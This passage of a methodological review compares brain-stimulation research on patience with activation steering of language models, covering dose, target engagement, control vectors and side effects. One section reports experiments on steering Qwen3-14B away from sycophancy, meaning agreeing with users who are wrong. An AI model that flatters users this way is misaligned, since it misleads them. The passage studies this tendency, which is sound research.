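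Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, turns this ratio into a general measure of dose:

η = |α| × ‖s‖ / r

Here ‖s‖ is the length of the steering vector as applied, and r is the average length of an unsteered activation at that layer. Using η makes it easier to compare doses across layers and models, but equal values can have different effects. In Mráz and Shenk's study, the same α was a much larger relative dose at layer 24 than at layer 48, yet it shifted written choices slightly less.

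The geometry gives one reason to expect a non-linear effect. Qwen3 and many other models rescale the residual stream before each layer uses it, so its direction matters more than its length. If the steering vector is at right angles to the activation, adding 8 percent of the activation's length turns it by about 5 degrees, 36 percent by 20 degrees and 63 percent by 32 degrees. The turn cannot exceed 90 degrees, however large α becomes. As it approaches that limit, the rescaled activation retains less and less of its original information, including the sums of money in the question.

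A second scale is the distance between the average activations for the two kinds of answer that produced the vector. In the earlier example with two numbers per activation, the averages were (4, 1) for the sooner answers and (1, 3) for the later ones, which are about 3.6 apart. With a vector of length one, α = 3.6 would move a typical later answer to where the sooner answers normally lie. α = 36 would move it ten times as far, probably to a place ordinary text never reaches. Expressing the dose as a percentage of the activation's total length can hide this, because activations may vary very little along the steering direction. A paper that rescales its vector should therefore also give the original length.

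### When steering leaves the normal range

Mráz and Shenk tested whether their vector affected planning as well as stated choices. They used TravelPlanner, a set of tasks in which a model writes a travel plan covering each day's transport, accommodation, meals and attractions. The model answered 180 requests at each strength, with the vector added at layer 40. The score was the share of commonsense checks that the plans passed.

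Moderate steering towards the long term raised the score, and steering towards the short term lowered it. At α = 128 the score fell again. Mráz and Shenk think it probably fell because such a strong vector pushes the activations far outside their normal range and makes the text less coherent. They don't know which checks changed. The rise at moderate strengths might come from greater patience or from a more systematic style, since Mráz and Shenk's long-term answers also tended to be more systematic.

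The fall at α = 128 also matters for the choices about money, because the most striking results there came from the same layer at strengths of −128 and 128. Some of that difference could come from general damage to the model. Damage is less likely to explain all of it, because the shift in choices was already visible at lower strengths and grew with strength. But anyone who wants to use the vector should rely on the size of the effect at strengths where the travel plans did not get worse.

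In the smaller model, output quality deteriorated at strengths of 60 and −60. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suspect that at these strengths the straight vector leaves the curve along which the model represents time. A researcher watching only their main measure, the score for the long-term answer, would have had little warning, because at layer 22 it rose by about 0.025 per unit of strength up to α = 50.

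### Choosing a strength under a capability limit

Raj's study offers a way to choose a steering strength without relying on the target measure alone. It covers seven behaviours, including the preference for immediate rewards that Panickssery and colleagues steered in 2024, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each behaviour, Raj built a vector from one set of questions and used a second set to choose the layer where steering worked best.

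Raj then tried strengths from −2 to 2 at that layer and measured accuracy on three multiple-choice tests, which cover academic knowledge, science and everyday reasoning. A strength passed if the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the change in accuracy stayed within a fixed limit on all three tests. The limits were losses of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points. Raj chose the passing strength with the largest effect on the behaviour, or zero if none helped, then kept that strength fixed and tested the behaviour and the three capabilities on new questions.

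The last step is necessary because the procedure looks for the largest effect within the limit. Some strengths will pass the first time only by luck. With four models, seven behaviours and two directions, there were 56 cases for each limit:

| Largest loss allowed | Cases with a usable strength | Confirmed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 (38%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 (73%) |
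| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 (77%) |

On average, steering raised the probability of the target answer by 12.5 percentage points on the questions used for selection and by 12.4 on the new ones. Most failures were on the capability tests. Under the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 cases kept their effect on behaviour, but only 9 stayed within the limit.

That figure is low partly because the tests are too short for such a strict limit. Suppose steering turns 4 percent of 1,500 answers from right to wrong and another 4 percent from wrong to right. Average accuracy hasn't changed, but the margin of error is about 1.4 points, so this steering strength still fails the 1-point limit.

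The 3-point limit also protects only the capabilities that its tests measure. At the strengths chosen under this limit, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 10 points on average, although the test had only 64 questions and most of the individual drops could have been chance. This is a serious gap for a study of time preference, because a model that can no longer work out what a delayed sum is worth might look impatient. The protected capabilities should include arithmetic with money and interest rates.

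### Reporting the whole dose-response curve

Testing one dose, or several from a narrow range, can't reveal a peak or a ceiling. *A dose-response characterization of transcranial magnetic stimulation intensity and evoked potential amplitude* examined how the DLPFC's electrical response depends on TMS intensity, but tested only intensities above the motor threshold. The researchers acknowledge that the response may already have reached its ceiling at those intensities.

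A stimulation study of patience should use a sham and at least three doses, preferably in the same people and in random order. It should report the stimulator setting, the motor threshold and the simulated field in the target region. It should also show each person's results as well as the average, because an average curve can be flat either when nobody responds or when people peak at different doses. If each person has only one session per dose, variation between sessions can't be distinguished from a personal response to the dose, a problem Laakso and colleagues note in their own data. Repeating at least one dose would help to separate the two.

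Steering researchers can test many more doses because each takes only computing time. They should start with a vector too small to change any answer and strengthen it in both directions until the output breaks down. At each strength they should report η, the strength relative to the gap between the two kinds of answer, the estimated discount rate, the accuracy on the protected tests and the share of unreadable answers. They should also name the layer and the tokens that received the vector, since adding it at every generated token is a larger intervention than adding it once. They then pick one strength by a rule fixed in advance and confirm it on new questions.

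### Checking target engagement

Target engagement is evidence that an intervention changed the internal activity the researcher meant to change. When researchers stimulate the motor cortex, a muscle twitch provides this evidence immediately. Elsewhere they need a scan or an EEG, and fMRI often shows no change at the stimulated site. *TMS Does Not Increase BOLD Activity at the Site of Stimulation* (Rafiei and Rahnev, 2022) reviewed studies that applied TMS inside an fMRI scanner. Of the 23 experiments on people at rest that stimulated regions other than the primary motor and visual cortex, seven reported more activity near the coil and 16 reported no change. The four experiments that located the coil most precisely all found no change, though each had only three to eight participants.

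The pulses may still have affected the neurons. Recordings in animals suggest that a pulse makes neurons fire more and then less, and fMRI is too slow to separate the two. Rafiei and Rahnev think the increase and decrease mostly cancel out. A missing fMRI response at the target is therefore weak evidence that the stimulation failed.

A better check is whether stimulation changes brain activity related to the choice. In the TPJ scanning study, stimulation made the coupling with the striatum depend less on the value of the delayed reward. The evidence is stronger if people with a larger change in the brain also show a larger change in patience. Most of the DLPFC experiments have neither kind of evidence, so we can conclude little about the region from a null result.

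A researcher can read every activation in a language model, but the easiest check is circular. Adding a steering vector for long-term preferences at layer 22 necessarily shifts the layer 22 activation in that vector's direction. The researcher has to measure the effect at a later decision variable, identified without using the steering vector. They also need to compare that effect with a natural one, such as how far the same variable moves when the delay in the question changes from a month to a year. If steering moves the variable many times further than any real question does, the dose is probably too high.

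*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes a more demanding test, the interchange intervention, which sets part of a model to the value it would have had with a different input. The activation patching in the smaller model worked this way. For steering, the researcher can copy the decision variable from the steered run into an unsteered one. If steering works through that variable, the unsteered model should become more patient too. The researcher can also reset the variable to its normal value during the steered run, which should remove the effect.

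Rios-Sialer and colleagues' patching results make attention in layer 24, just above the layers where their steering worked best, a reasonable place to try this. If resetting the attention output left the steered answers just as patient, the vector would be changing them through other parts of the model.

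## Controls for off-target effects

A TMS pulse that reaches the DLPFC also makes a noise, taps the scalp, twitches facial muscles and excites neighboring tissue, and any of these might change what a person chooses. A control condition reproduces some of these side effects without the claimed cause. If choices change just as much in the control condition, the claimed cause probably wasn't responsible. No single control reproduces all the side effects, so researchers have to decide which ones matter most for their claim.

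### What people hear and feel

The click of a TMS coil can change behaviour by itself. Duecker and Sack (2013), in *Pre-Stimulus Sham TMS Facilitates Target Detection*, had 18 people press a key as soon as a striped patch flashed on the left or right of a screen. A shielded coil gave a pulse too weak to affect the brain 100 to 300 milliseconds before the patch appeared. People reacted faster when the click came 150 to 250 milliseconds before the patch, probably because it served as a warning. They were also about 5 milliseconds faster when the coil was on the same side as the patch.

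Comparing stimulation with no stimulation at all can be badly misleading. People took about 286 milliseconds on average to respond on trials with a click, and 295 in a separate block without clicks. When the experimenters mixed silent trials in among trials with a click, people took 377 milliseconds on the silent ones, apparently because the missing click surprised them. A coil that clicked but had no direct effect on the brain would therefore seem to speed people up by about 90 milliseconds compared with the mixed-in silent trials, but by only about 10 compared with the separate block.

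In most of the TMS experiments on patience, the pulses came before the choices, and the click of a pulse can't serve as a cue for a choice made minutes later. But discomfort and expectations can last longer. Bergmann and Hartwigsen cite an experiment in which people who found TMS more unpleasant did worse on a working memory task.

Many shams imitate real stimulation poorly. Holding the coil away from the head keeps the sound in the air, but removes the tap on the scalp and most of the sound that travels through bone. The flipped coil in Ballard's experiment probably had the same weakness, and participants had the real and sham sessions only 20 minutes apart, so they could easily compare the two. The most realistic shams combine masking noise, foam under the coil and a mild electric shock to the skin. Even then, Bergmann and Hartwigsen expect experienced participants to notice a difference.

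Sham tDCS has a similar problem at the strengths that researchers use to study patience. *Can Transcranial Electrical Stimulation Localize Brain Function?* (Karabanov, Saturnino and colleagues, 2019) reports that sham feels fairly similar to real stimulation up to 1 milliampere, although newer work questions even that. Sham is clearly less convincing from 1.5 milliamperes upwards, and most of the patience experiments used 1.5 or 2. A compact ring of electrodes, like the one He, Chen and colleagues placed over the DLPFC, may keep the sham convincing up to 3 milliamperes.

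### Nerves in the scalp

Even if participants can't tell real tDCS from sham, the current may affect them through the skin. Majdi, Asamoah and Mc Laughlin (2023), in *Reinterpreting published tDCS results*, point out that up to 75 percent of the current may never reach the brain. The electric field in the brain is usually at most about 1 volt per metre, while the field at the trigeminal nerve, which serves the face and forehead, can reach 20. Signals from this nerve can activate the locus coeruleus, a small group of cells in the brainstem that releases noradrenaline. Noradrenaline makes the cortex more excitable and affects attention and learning. A current through the forehead might therefore change how people perform without acting directly on the cortex beneath it.

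Majdi and colleagues reread six experiments in which tDCS affected working memory or related brain activity in healthy people. All six teams had attributed the effects to current in the brain. But the standard sham switches off the current in both the scalp and the brain, so comparing it with real stimulation can't separate their effects. Majdi and colleagues propose another control, which keeps the current on and numbs the scalp with an anaesthetic. If the effect persists, the nerves in the numbed skin didn't cause it.

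Their reinterpretation contains no new data, and they chose these six studies because each offered a mechanism they could reinterpret. It makes the scalp route a serious possibility but doesn't show that this route produced any of the six results.

The patience experiments give mixed evidence on whether stimulation acts through scalp nerves and noradrenaline. Scalp nerves lie under both electrodes, which could explain why reversing the current made no significant difference in Moro and colleagues' experiment on the orbitofrontal cortex. But He, Chen and colleagues found a lower k with electrodes over the left DLPFC and no effect with them over the right. If noradrenaline were the cause, the side should not have mattered much.

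Numbing the skin doesn't block every indirect route by which the current can affect the brain. Karabanov and colleagues note that the current can also reach the retina and the balance organs of the inner ear. Alternating current is a particular problem because the retina responds most to changing signals. With some electrode arrangements, 0.5 milliamperes may be enough to stimulate the retina, and Kapetaniou and colleagues used 1.5 milliamperes in their experiment on patience.

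Karabanov and colleagues describe an experiment in which alternating current synchronized people's slight natural muscle tremor with the current. Aiming at the motor cortex or the prefrontal cortex had this effect, but both also made people see flickering light, so the flicker may have caused the synchronization. A compact ring of electrodes over the motor cortex affected the tremor without any flicker, which is better evidence for a direct effect on the brain.

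### Spread to neighbouring tissue

A TMS coil's field also reaches the tissue around the target, and a neighbouring region can receive a stronger field than the target does. Numssen, van der Burght and Hartwigsen (2023), in *Revisiting the focality of non-invasive brain stimulation*, simulated the field in the heads of 11 people. When they aimed at either of two neighbouring spots in the motor cortex, that spot received a stronger field than the other. The same was true of two spots in the lower parietal lobe, close to the TPJ. But when they aimed at the rear of the inferior frontal gyrus, a fold at the side of the frontal lobe, the front of the gyrus received the stronger field on average because it lies closer to the scalp.

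Turning the stimulator down does not make the field more selective for the target, because the field weakens by the same proportion everywhere. If the field in a neighbouring brain region is 1.2 times as strong as in the target at full output, the ratio is still 1.2 at half output.

Numssen and colleagues recommend simulating the field before the experiment, so that researchers can drop any target they can't separate from its neighbours. After the experiment, researchers can compare each person's field strength in each region with the change in that person's behaviour. If impatience increased more in people with a stronger field in the DLPFC, and the field in the neighbouring regions made no difference, that would be good evidence that the DLPFC was responsible. This method makes use of the differences in field strength caused by differences between people's heads, but it needs a larger sample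 than most patience experiments had.

### Spread to connected regions

Field simulations can't rule out effects on distant regions, because signals travel there from the target along axons. *Causal Inferences in Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation Research* (Hobot, Klincewicz and colleagues, 2021) sets out the usual reasoning as a formal argument: if a mental process takes place in a region, pulses there will change performance; pulses there do change performance; therefore, the process takes place there. The conclusion doesn't follow, because pulses could also change performance if the process took place in a connected region. Scanning the target to confirm that its activity changed strengthens the case but doesn't rule out this possibility.

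Bence Ölveczky's laboratory discovered by accident how misleading such reasoning can be. The researchers trained rats to press a lever in a precise pattern. When they temporarily silenced part of the motor cortex with the drug muscimol, the rats could no longer do it. According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, Ölveczky then accidentally damaged one rat's motor cortex during an injection and decided to test whether permanent destruction would have the same effect.

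Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015), in *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing*, found that rats with motor cortex lesions performed a learned skill as usual on their first day back in training. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, reported the same contrast between temporary silencing and permanent damage in songbirds, whose song suffered when the team temporarily silenced a region they can sing without.

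Otchy and colleagues conclude that suddenly silencing a region disrupts the circuits that normally receive its signals, even in functions that don't depend on the region. Permanent lesions had similar effects at first, but these wore off by themselves. It seems less likely that other regions took over the skill after the damage, because the rats needed the motor cortex to learn it. In The Scientist's *Complications of Brain Manipulations*, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, who took no part in the study, says that such distant effects were easy to suspect but that nobody had demonstrated them so explicitly.

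TMS is much milder than muscimol, so it may not disrupt human circuits in the same way. But the evidence on patience follows a similar pattern. TMS over the DLPFC made people more impatient in some experiments, while several combinations of frontal injury left discounting largely unchanged.

The opposite mistake is also possible in language models. When researchers delete the output of an attention head, one of the units that make up a layer's attention, later parts of the model often change their own output and make up some of the loss. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda studied this self-repair in several families of models in 2024 and found that it was usually incomplete and varied widely between prompts. Part of it is a by-product of rescaling, which enlarges what remains in the residual stream if a deletion has reduced the stream's magnitude.

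A brain region can seem necessary because the circuits it feeds have not yet adjusted to its loss. In a model, later layers can adjust within the same run, which can make a deleted component seem unnecessary. Deletion can also exaggerate a component's importance, because it gives later layers an input unlike any they received in training. Copying in an activation from another ordinary prompt, as Rios-Sialer and colleagues did in their patching experiments, reduces this risk.

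### Choosing between sham, another region and another task

Each of the main controls for brain stimulation leaves a different explanation open:

| Control | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sham | Expectations, sound and touch, as far as it imitates them | Scalp nerves in tDCS; effects on the wrong part of the brain |
| Real current with a numbed scalp | Nerves in the numbed skin | The retina and organs of balance; spread within the brain |
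| The same stimulation over another region | Sound, touch and general effects of stimulation, if both sites feel alike | Spread from the target to other regions; effects of the control site itself |
| Another task after the same stimulation | General changes in attention, memory or effort, if the tasks are equally hard | Which region was responsible |

Bergmann and Hartwigsen prefer a well-matched control region to a sham, but would include a sham as an additional baseline. A good match is hard to find. The most common choice is the vertex, where the cortex lies deeper and mainly serves the lower body. Pulses there are also less unpleasant than pulses over the front of the head, so the vertex is a poor match for the DLPFC.

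The vertex may not be neutral either. In a scanning experiment that Bergmann and Hartwigsen cite, slow pulses over it reduced activity across the default mode network, a set of regions involved in autobiographical memory and thinking about oneself. Taking the viewpoint of one's future self may depend on the same network, and Soutschek and colleagues used the vertex as the control for the TPJ when they tested a theory about this ability. Their pulses followed a different pattern and may not have had the same effect. But without a sham group, they couldn't separate an effect of the vertex pulses from the effect of practice.

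A good control task for patience would use similar sums of money and equally hard arithmetic, but no delays. For example, people could choose between two sets of payments that all arrive today. Choices about risk would also be a useful control, since the pulses in Essex's study changed those too.

Whichever control they use, researchers need to test directly whether the effect at the target differs from the control effect. An effect with a p-value of 0.04 at the target may be almost the same size as one with a p-value of 0.10 at a control site, even though only the first counts as significant.

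### Random vectors

Like brain stimulation, a steering vector can change answers in unintended ways. Any large addition to the residual stream disturbs the model's computation, and the disturbance may happen to favour one answer. The usual control is a random vector of the same length as the steering vector.

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A random vector is almost always nearly orthogonal to a given steering vector. If each vector has n numbers, their cosine is typically about 1/√n away from zero. Llama 2-7B-Chat uses 4,096 numbers per token, which gives 1/64, or about 0.016. Making a random control vector exactly orthogonal to the steering vector therefore changes it very little.

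Mráz and Shenk used one random orthogonal vector at each layer. For questions with time words, they compare the random vectors' largest effect, 5.6 points, with 59.4 points for their own vector at layer 44. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because 5.6 is a shift from the unsteered share, whereas 59.4 is the gap between positive and negative steering. Their own vector's largest shift from the unsteered share was 43.1 points, still almost eight times the largest shift from a random vector.

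The case is weaker for questions without time words, where random vectors moved choices by up to 5.5 points. Mráz and Shenk's vector still moved choices far more at layer 44, but at layer 24 its gap was only 4.6 points, less than the strongest random vector's shift. There is therefore little evidence that their vector's direction mattered at layer 24 for these questions.

Random vectors had more effect on choices about money. If steering had no effect, the indifference multiplier under negative steering divided by the multiplier under positive steering would be 1. With Mráz and Shenk's vector at the greatest strength, this ratio ranged from 4.55 to 14.46 across the seven layers, compared with 0.39 to 1.69 with random vectors. Reversing a random vector therefore changed the multiplier by a factor of up to 2.6.

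The real vector had a larger effect than a random vector at every layer, and always in the intended direction. But at this strength, a random vector can cause a twofold change in how much extra money the model requires for waiting, so a change of that size would not be evidence that a vector controls patience.

One random vector per layer also gives little idea of how much random vectors vary. If a researcher tests B control vectors and the real one beats them all, the smallest possible p-value is:

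p = 1 / (B + 1)

With one control vector this is 0.5, and reaching 0.01 takes 99.

### Shuffled labels and matched side effects

Two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, because it is more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore matched their control vectors on side effects instead of length. They scaled each vector until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount, which they measured with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

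KL = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the probability of a next token without steering, q is its probability with steering, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Luo and colleagues aimed for an average between 0.09 and 0.11. If only two tokens were possible, changing their probabilities from 50 percent each to 71 and 29 percent would give about 0.1.

Researchers tested a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with users who are wrong. It raised the average score on 128 questions by 4.23. They compared it with 320 control vectors of each of three kinds. The first kind was random, and the second was random within the eight directions in which the model's activations varied most.

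Luo and colleagues made the third kind of control by shuffling labels. For each pair of texts used to make the real vector, such as a sycophantic and an honest answer, they in effect chose at random which text to subtract from the other. The resulting vector comes from the same texts but should no longer consistently represent honesty.

| Control vectors | Spread of cosines with the real vector (standard deviation) | Effect that 95% of them fell below | Number that beat the real vector |
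|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.014 | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Random within the eight main directions | 0.34 | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Label-shuffled | 0.58 | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

The real vector clearly outperformed the first two groups but narrowly failed the test against shuffled labels (corrected p = 0.016, threshold 0.01). However, many shuffled vectors pointed in much the same direction as the real one. About a quarter had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with it, and the four that outperformed it were all above 0.8.

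Suppose, as an extreme example, that 250 pairs of texts all give the same difference, d. If the coin flips keep the sign of 130 differences and reverse the other 120, the shuffled average is (130 − 120) / 250 × d, or 0.04d. This vector is short but points in the same direction as d, so rescaling it to full length gives d again. Using more pairs doesn't solve the problem. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting the cosines between the shuffled and real vectors, so that readers can see how different the controls were.

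Beating random vectors is also weak evidence that an effect is specific to the real vector. In Luo and colleagues' tests, random vectors had on average 26.5 percent of the real vector's effect, while control vectors that overlapped with it only slightly (a cosine of about 0.3) had 73 percent. They made this comparison after seeing the results, and for only one behaviour at one layer. If the same is true for time preference, a vector for abstract language that partly overlapped with Mráz and Shenk's vector could produce most of its effect, and testing more random vectors would not reveal this.

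### Vectors that only push an answer

A steering vector can beat every random control even if all it does is make one answer more likely. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, found such a vector in a test of logic. They gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct pairs of statements and asked whether the first implied or contradicted the second. The model correctly answered that "Alice is a friend of Bob" implies "Bob is a friend of Alice", but it missed all 4,957 contradictions, such as the one between "Alice is married to Bob" and "Alice is married to Alice".

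In one experiment, researchers built a vector by subtracting a model's average activation on questions it got wrong from its average on those it got right. When they added the vector only on the types of question with contradictions, accuracy on those questions rose from 0 to 100 percent. They then added it on 500 questions the model had already been answering correctly. Accuracy fell from 99.6 to 40.4 percent because the model wrongly answered "contradiction" 298 times.

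Yuan and Vlachos also raised the model's score for the word "contradiction" directly, without changing the earlier activations. On three other reasoning tests, this gave exactly the same accuracy as steering. Adding the vector only when the model wrote its final label produced the full effect, while adding it only during the preceding reasoning had no effect, which also suggests that the vector acted on the label.

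Random and orthogonal vectors of the same length did not change the answers. Researchers who used only those controls would therefore have mistaken a push towards one word for better reasoning.

Yuan and Vlachos write that no steering strength fixed the contradictions without damaging the other answers. But their table shows that, with the vector applied to every question, accuracy on the whole benchmark was 100 percent at strengths from 0.25 to 1 and collapsed only at 1.5, the strength they used. If the table is right, the vector could have been useful at a lower strength.

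Luo and colleagues used a related test for sycophancy. They took 64 facts and wrote two prompts for each, one in which the user states a wrong answer and one in which the user states the right one. A vector that makes a model more truthful should improve performance on the first prompt without worsening it on the second. Steering improved performance when the user was wrong in all four combinations of two models and two scoring methods. In three, it also worsened performance when the user was right, so the vector may simply have made the models contradict the user.

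A test of patience needs the same kind of reversal, which payments can provide. Suppose the model can pay 100 dollars now or 120 dollars in 30 days. At k = 0.013, the later payment is equivalent to paying 86 dollars today, so the model should pay later. At k = 0.005, it is equivalent to paying 104 dollars today, so the model should pay now. A vector that lowers k should therefore make the model choose "later" more often when it receives money and "now" more often when it pays. A vector that only favours the word "later" would increase that answer in both cases.

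Researchers should also include offers in which waiting pays less, such as 100 dollars now or 90 dollars in a year, where even a very patient chooser would take the money now. Mráz and Shenk's money test had no such offers and involved no payments.

### Side effects on other abilities

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) introduced SteerScope, a set of 15 measures of what steering changes and how reliably. They tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, for making two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, express particular concepts in their answers. They measured side effects including changes in fluency, relevance to the instruction, knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness, social bias and resistance to harmful requests.

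Side effects generally grew as steering became stronger. No activation steering method beat prompting at expressing the concepts without also causing worse side effects on average. One of the most effective methods adjusts its strength for each token. In the larger model, it raised the concept-expression score by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2, but it worsened the side-effect measures by an average of 12 percent of their range.

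The simplest method, which adds the difference between two average activations, is also the closest to Mráz and Shenk's. In the smaller model it compared badly with a prompt:

| Change on a scale from 0 to 2 | Prompt | Difference between averages |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in expressing the concept | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| Loss of relevance to the instruction | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Loss of fluency | 0.01 | 0.26 |

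These results come from fairly small models, with this method applied at only one layer, and the ranking could differ for preferences. They still make it necessary to compare a steering vector with a prompt such as "give more weight to the long term". If the prompt changes patience as much with fewer side effects, there is little practical reason to use the vector, although it may be useful for studying how the model works.

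A better score is as much a sign of an off-target effect as a worse one. Some weak steering vectors improved performance on unrelated tests, and the improvement disappeared or turned into a loss when Yang and colleagues reversed the vectors. This suggests that the vectors also carried concepts other than the intended one. The better travel plans under Mráz and Shenk's moderate long-term steering may be a similar case.

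None of SteerScope's measures covers other economic preferences. A study of patience should add choices about risk and about sharing money, because a vector that changes all three is not specific to patience.

### Whether a model can notice steering

Noticing the stimulation may itself change a person's behavior, and something similar may be possible in a language model. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added vectors for particular concepts to the activations of Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported one and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials.

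The model Lindsey tested noticed steering too rarely for noticing to explain a large shift in choices, even though Lindsey asked it directly, which a study of patience would not do. But a model that reasons before it answers might comment on a sudden shift towards the short term, or correct for it. Researchers can search the written reasoning for such comments. They can also ask the steered model, in a separate run, whether anything seems unusual, and repeat the question with a random vector and with no vector. Without those comparisons, a model that often reports something unusual even when it isn't steered would seem to have detected the steering.

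The people or models that rate steered text should also be blinded to which vector produced it and to the direction in which the researchers expect it to shift.

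## Finding out which variable the intervention changed

Researchers can rule out every side effect of an intervention and still mislabel its effect. In *Pre-supplementary motor area strengthens reward sensitivity in intertemporal choice* (2024), Vural, Katruss and Soutschek applied TMS near the midline at the top of the frontal lobe while 32 people chose between a sooner reward of 1 to 4.50 euros and a later reward of 5 euros. The pulses cut the odds of choosing the later reward by 40 percent, which looks like impatience.

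The team then fitted a drift diffusion model, which uses response times as well as choices. It treats a decision as a running total of evidence that starts somewhere between the two options and drifts until it reaches one of them. A shift in the starting point would mean a bias towards one option, and a longer distance would mean more caution. The pulses reduced the weight people gave to the size of the rewards, but changed neither the starting point nor the distance. People apparently took the sooner money because the extra euros mattered less to them.

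A steering researcher can look for the same difference without response times, by fitting the model's log-odds of waiting to the amounts and the delay D:

log-odds of waiting = p + b × ln(later amount / sooner amount) − c × ln(1 + D)

Steeper discounting should raise c. A vector that makes the model less sensitive to money lowers b, one that only favours the sooner answer lowers p, and one that adds choice noise shrinks both b and c.

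### Restraining an impulse or valuing the future

The longest dispute over which variable an intervention changed concerns the DLPFC. According to the self-control theory of Figner and colleagues, it restrains the pull of immediate money. Kapetaniou and Soutschek, in *Beyond impulse control* (2025), argue that it instead builds and updates the value of future rewards in working memory. Money in six months is harder to picture than money today, so the brain has to work harder to value it. On this view, disrupting the DLPFC reduces the value people give to future money without changing the pull of immediate money.

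Both theories explain why people might choose immediate money more often after TMS. Kapetaniou and Soutschek object that researchers favored the first theory because the DLPFC is active in other tasks that need control. This is a reverse inference, which means reasoning from activity in a region to one mental process when the region is involved in several.

If patience depends on restraint, people who are good at restraining themselves should be patient. Psychologists measure restraint with tasks such as the stop-signal task, in which people must withhold a key press when a signal appears. In *Self-regulation and obesity*, a study of 153 people, steeper discounting correlated −0.01 with the general stop-signal measure and 0.01 with a version about food. People with better working memory tended to discount less (a correlation of −0.21).

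But the margin of error on each correlation is about 0.16, so the true values could be closer than they look. *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice*, a review, calls the findings on inhibition mostly inconclusive, which is weaker than showing that there is no link. Withholding a key press for a fraction of a second may also have little in common with turning down money.

The evidence linking working memory to patience is also incomplete. Kapetaniou and Soutschek cite brain scans in which DLPFC activity related to demanding working memory was higher when people made patient choices, particularly when the options were close in value. But when Kapetaniou, Vural and Soutschek used alternating current to improve people's working memory, those people did not become more patient.

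Figner's two null results are still the best evidence for restraint. *Activity in dlPFC and its effective connectivity to vmPFC* proposes that the DLPFC adjusts value only while a person is choosing. If so, the future-value theory can explain why ratings of single rewards stayed the same, but not why choices between two delayed rewards stayed the same too.

Scans have not settled the matter because each side can explain the same activity. People become more patient when an offer spells out its zeros, as in "20 dollars now and 0 dollars in two weeks". Kapetaniou and Soutschek report that this wording also lowered DLPFC activity during patient choices. The researchers who ran the scans took this to mean that those choices required less control, while Kapetaniou and Soutschek think they required less representation of something abstract. But Ballard and colleagues, two of whom worked on those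 scans, say the same experiment found no difference in the DLPFC.

If the zeros reduce the DLPFC's work, disrupting the DLPFC should matter less when the zeros are present, and the gap between the two wordings should grow. Ballard and colleagues found that TMS shrank the gap in 18 of 27 people. The change was significant relative to choices made two days earlier but not relative to sham stimulation, so the evidence is weak, and it doesn't favour either explanation.

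### Large sums and the TPJ as tests

Ballard and colleagues argue that the reduced magnitude effect supports restraint as the explanation, and at first it seems to. They had earlier found that hunger made people more impatient about large sums, and that having to justify a choice made them more patient about small ones.

Ballard and colleagues' case against explanations based on value assumes, from Figner's experiment, that TMS over the DLPFC doesn't change value. Kapetaniou and Soutschek deny that assumption, so the result can't count against them. Ballard and colleagues also leave another explanation open. People may judge an offer by recalling similar experiences, and large sums, such as a monthly salary, usually come after long waits, so a two-week delay seems short by comparison. TMS could have made such memories harder to recall. The small sums are also a problem for the self-control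 theory. If the DLPFC helps people resist immediate money, TMS should have made 20 dollars today more tempting too, but the main analysis found no such change.

The TPJ experiment fits the future-value theory better. Soutschek and colleagues had considered that the TPJ might promote patience without involving the DLPFC. But in the scanner, DLPFC activity rose with the value of the delayed reward, and disrupting the TPJ weakened this relation compared with disrupting the vertex (p = 0.03). That would make sense if the DLPFC represents a future value that people build partly by imagining the future. If the DLPFC only held back impulses, we would have less reason to expect its activity to track the delayed reward's value, although a more valuable reward might also be a better reason to hold back.

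Soutschek co-authored both the report of this experiment and the theory it supports, and the later paper overstates the result. It says that disrupting the TPJ weakens the representation of delayed rewards in the striatum as well as the DLPFC. The experiment found no significant change in how the striatum responded to value, only in its coupling with the TPJ. *Thinking about others and the future* suggests that the TPJ could work by raising the value of future rewards or by controlling a bias towards one's present viewpoint, which would be another kind of restraint.

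*Beta-Band Stimulation of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Through tACS Alters Mental Time Travel* complicates the future-value theory. Alternating current over both sides of the DLPFC helped people judge whether events came before or after 2014 or 2024, but not 2034. If the region specialised in the abstract future, stimulation should have helped only with 2034. However, people got more than 99 percent of these questions right, so the result depends on a small number of errors.

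The DLPFC probably helps to value future rewards, mostly because its activity tracks that value and changes when the TPJ is disrupted. This evidence doesn't rule out that the DLPFC also helps people resist immediate rewards. A better version of Figner's test could separate the two explanations by having people choose between money in a month and more money in a year. They would have no immediate reward to resist, so the self-control theory predicts that disrupting the DLPFC would have no effect, while the future-value theory predicts more impatience. The experiment would need many more than 18 people per group.

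### What a long-term vector may contain

Abstraction causes a similar problem in steering. Mráz and Shenk note that the long-term answers in their data tend to be systemic and preventive as well as abstract, while the short-term ones tend to be local and reactive. The difference between the average activations for the two kinds of answer includes all these traits. The vector may therefore make the model answer in the style of a strategist, with patience as one consequence.

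Steering shifted advice about money in the intended direction at every layer, which counts against this explanation. Both options in those questions were sums of money, neither more strategic or preventive than the other, and the model was told to answer in just a few words, which left little room for differences in style.

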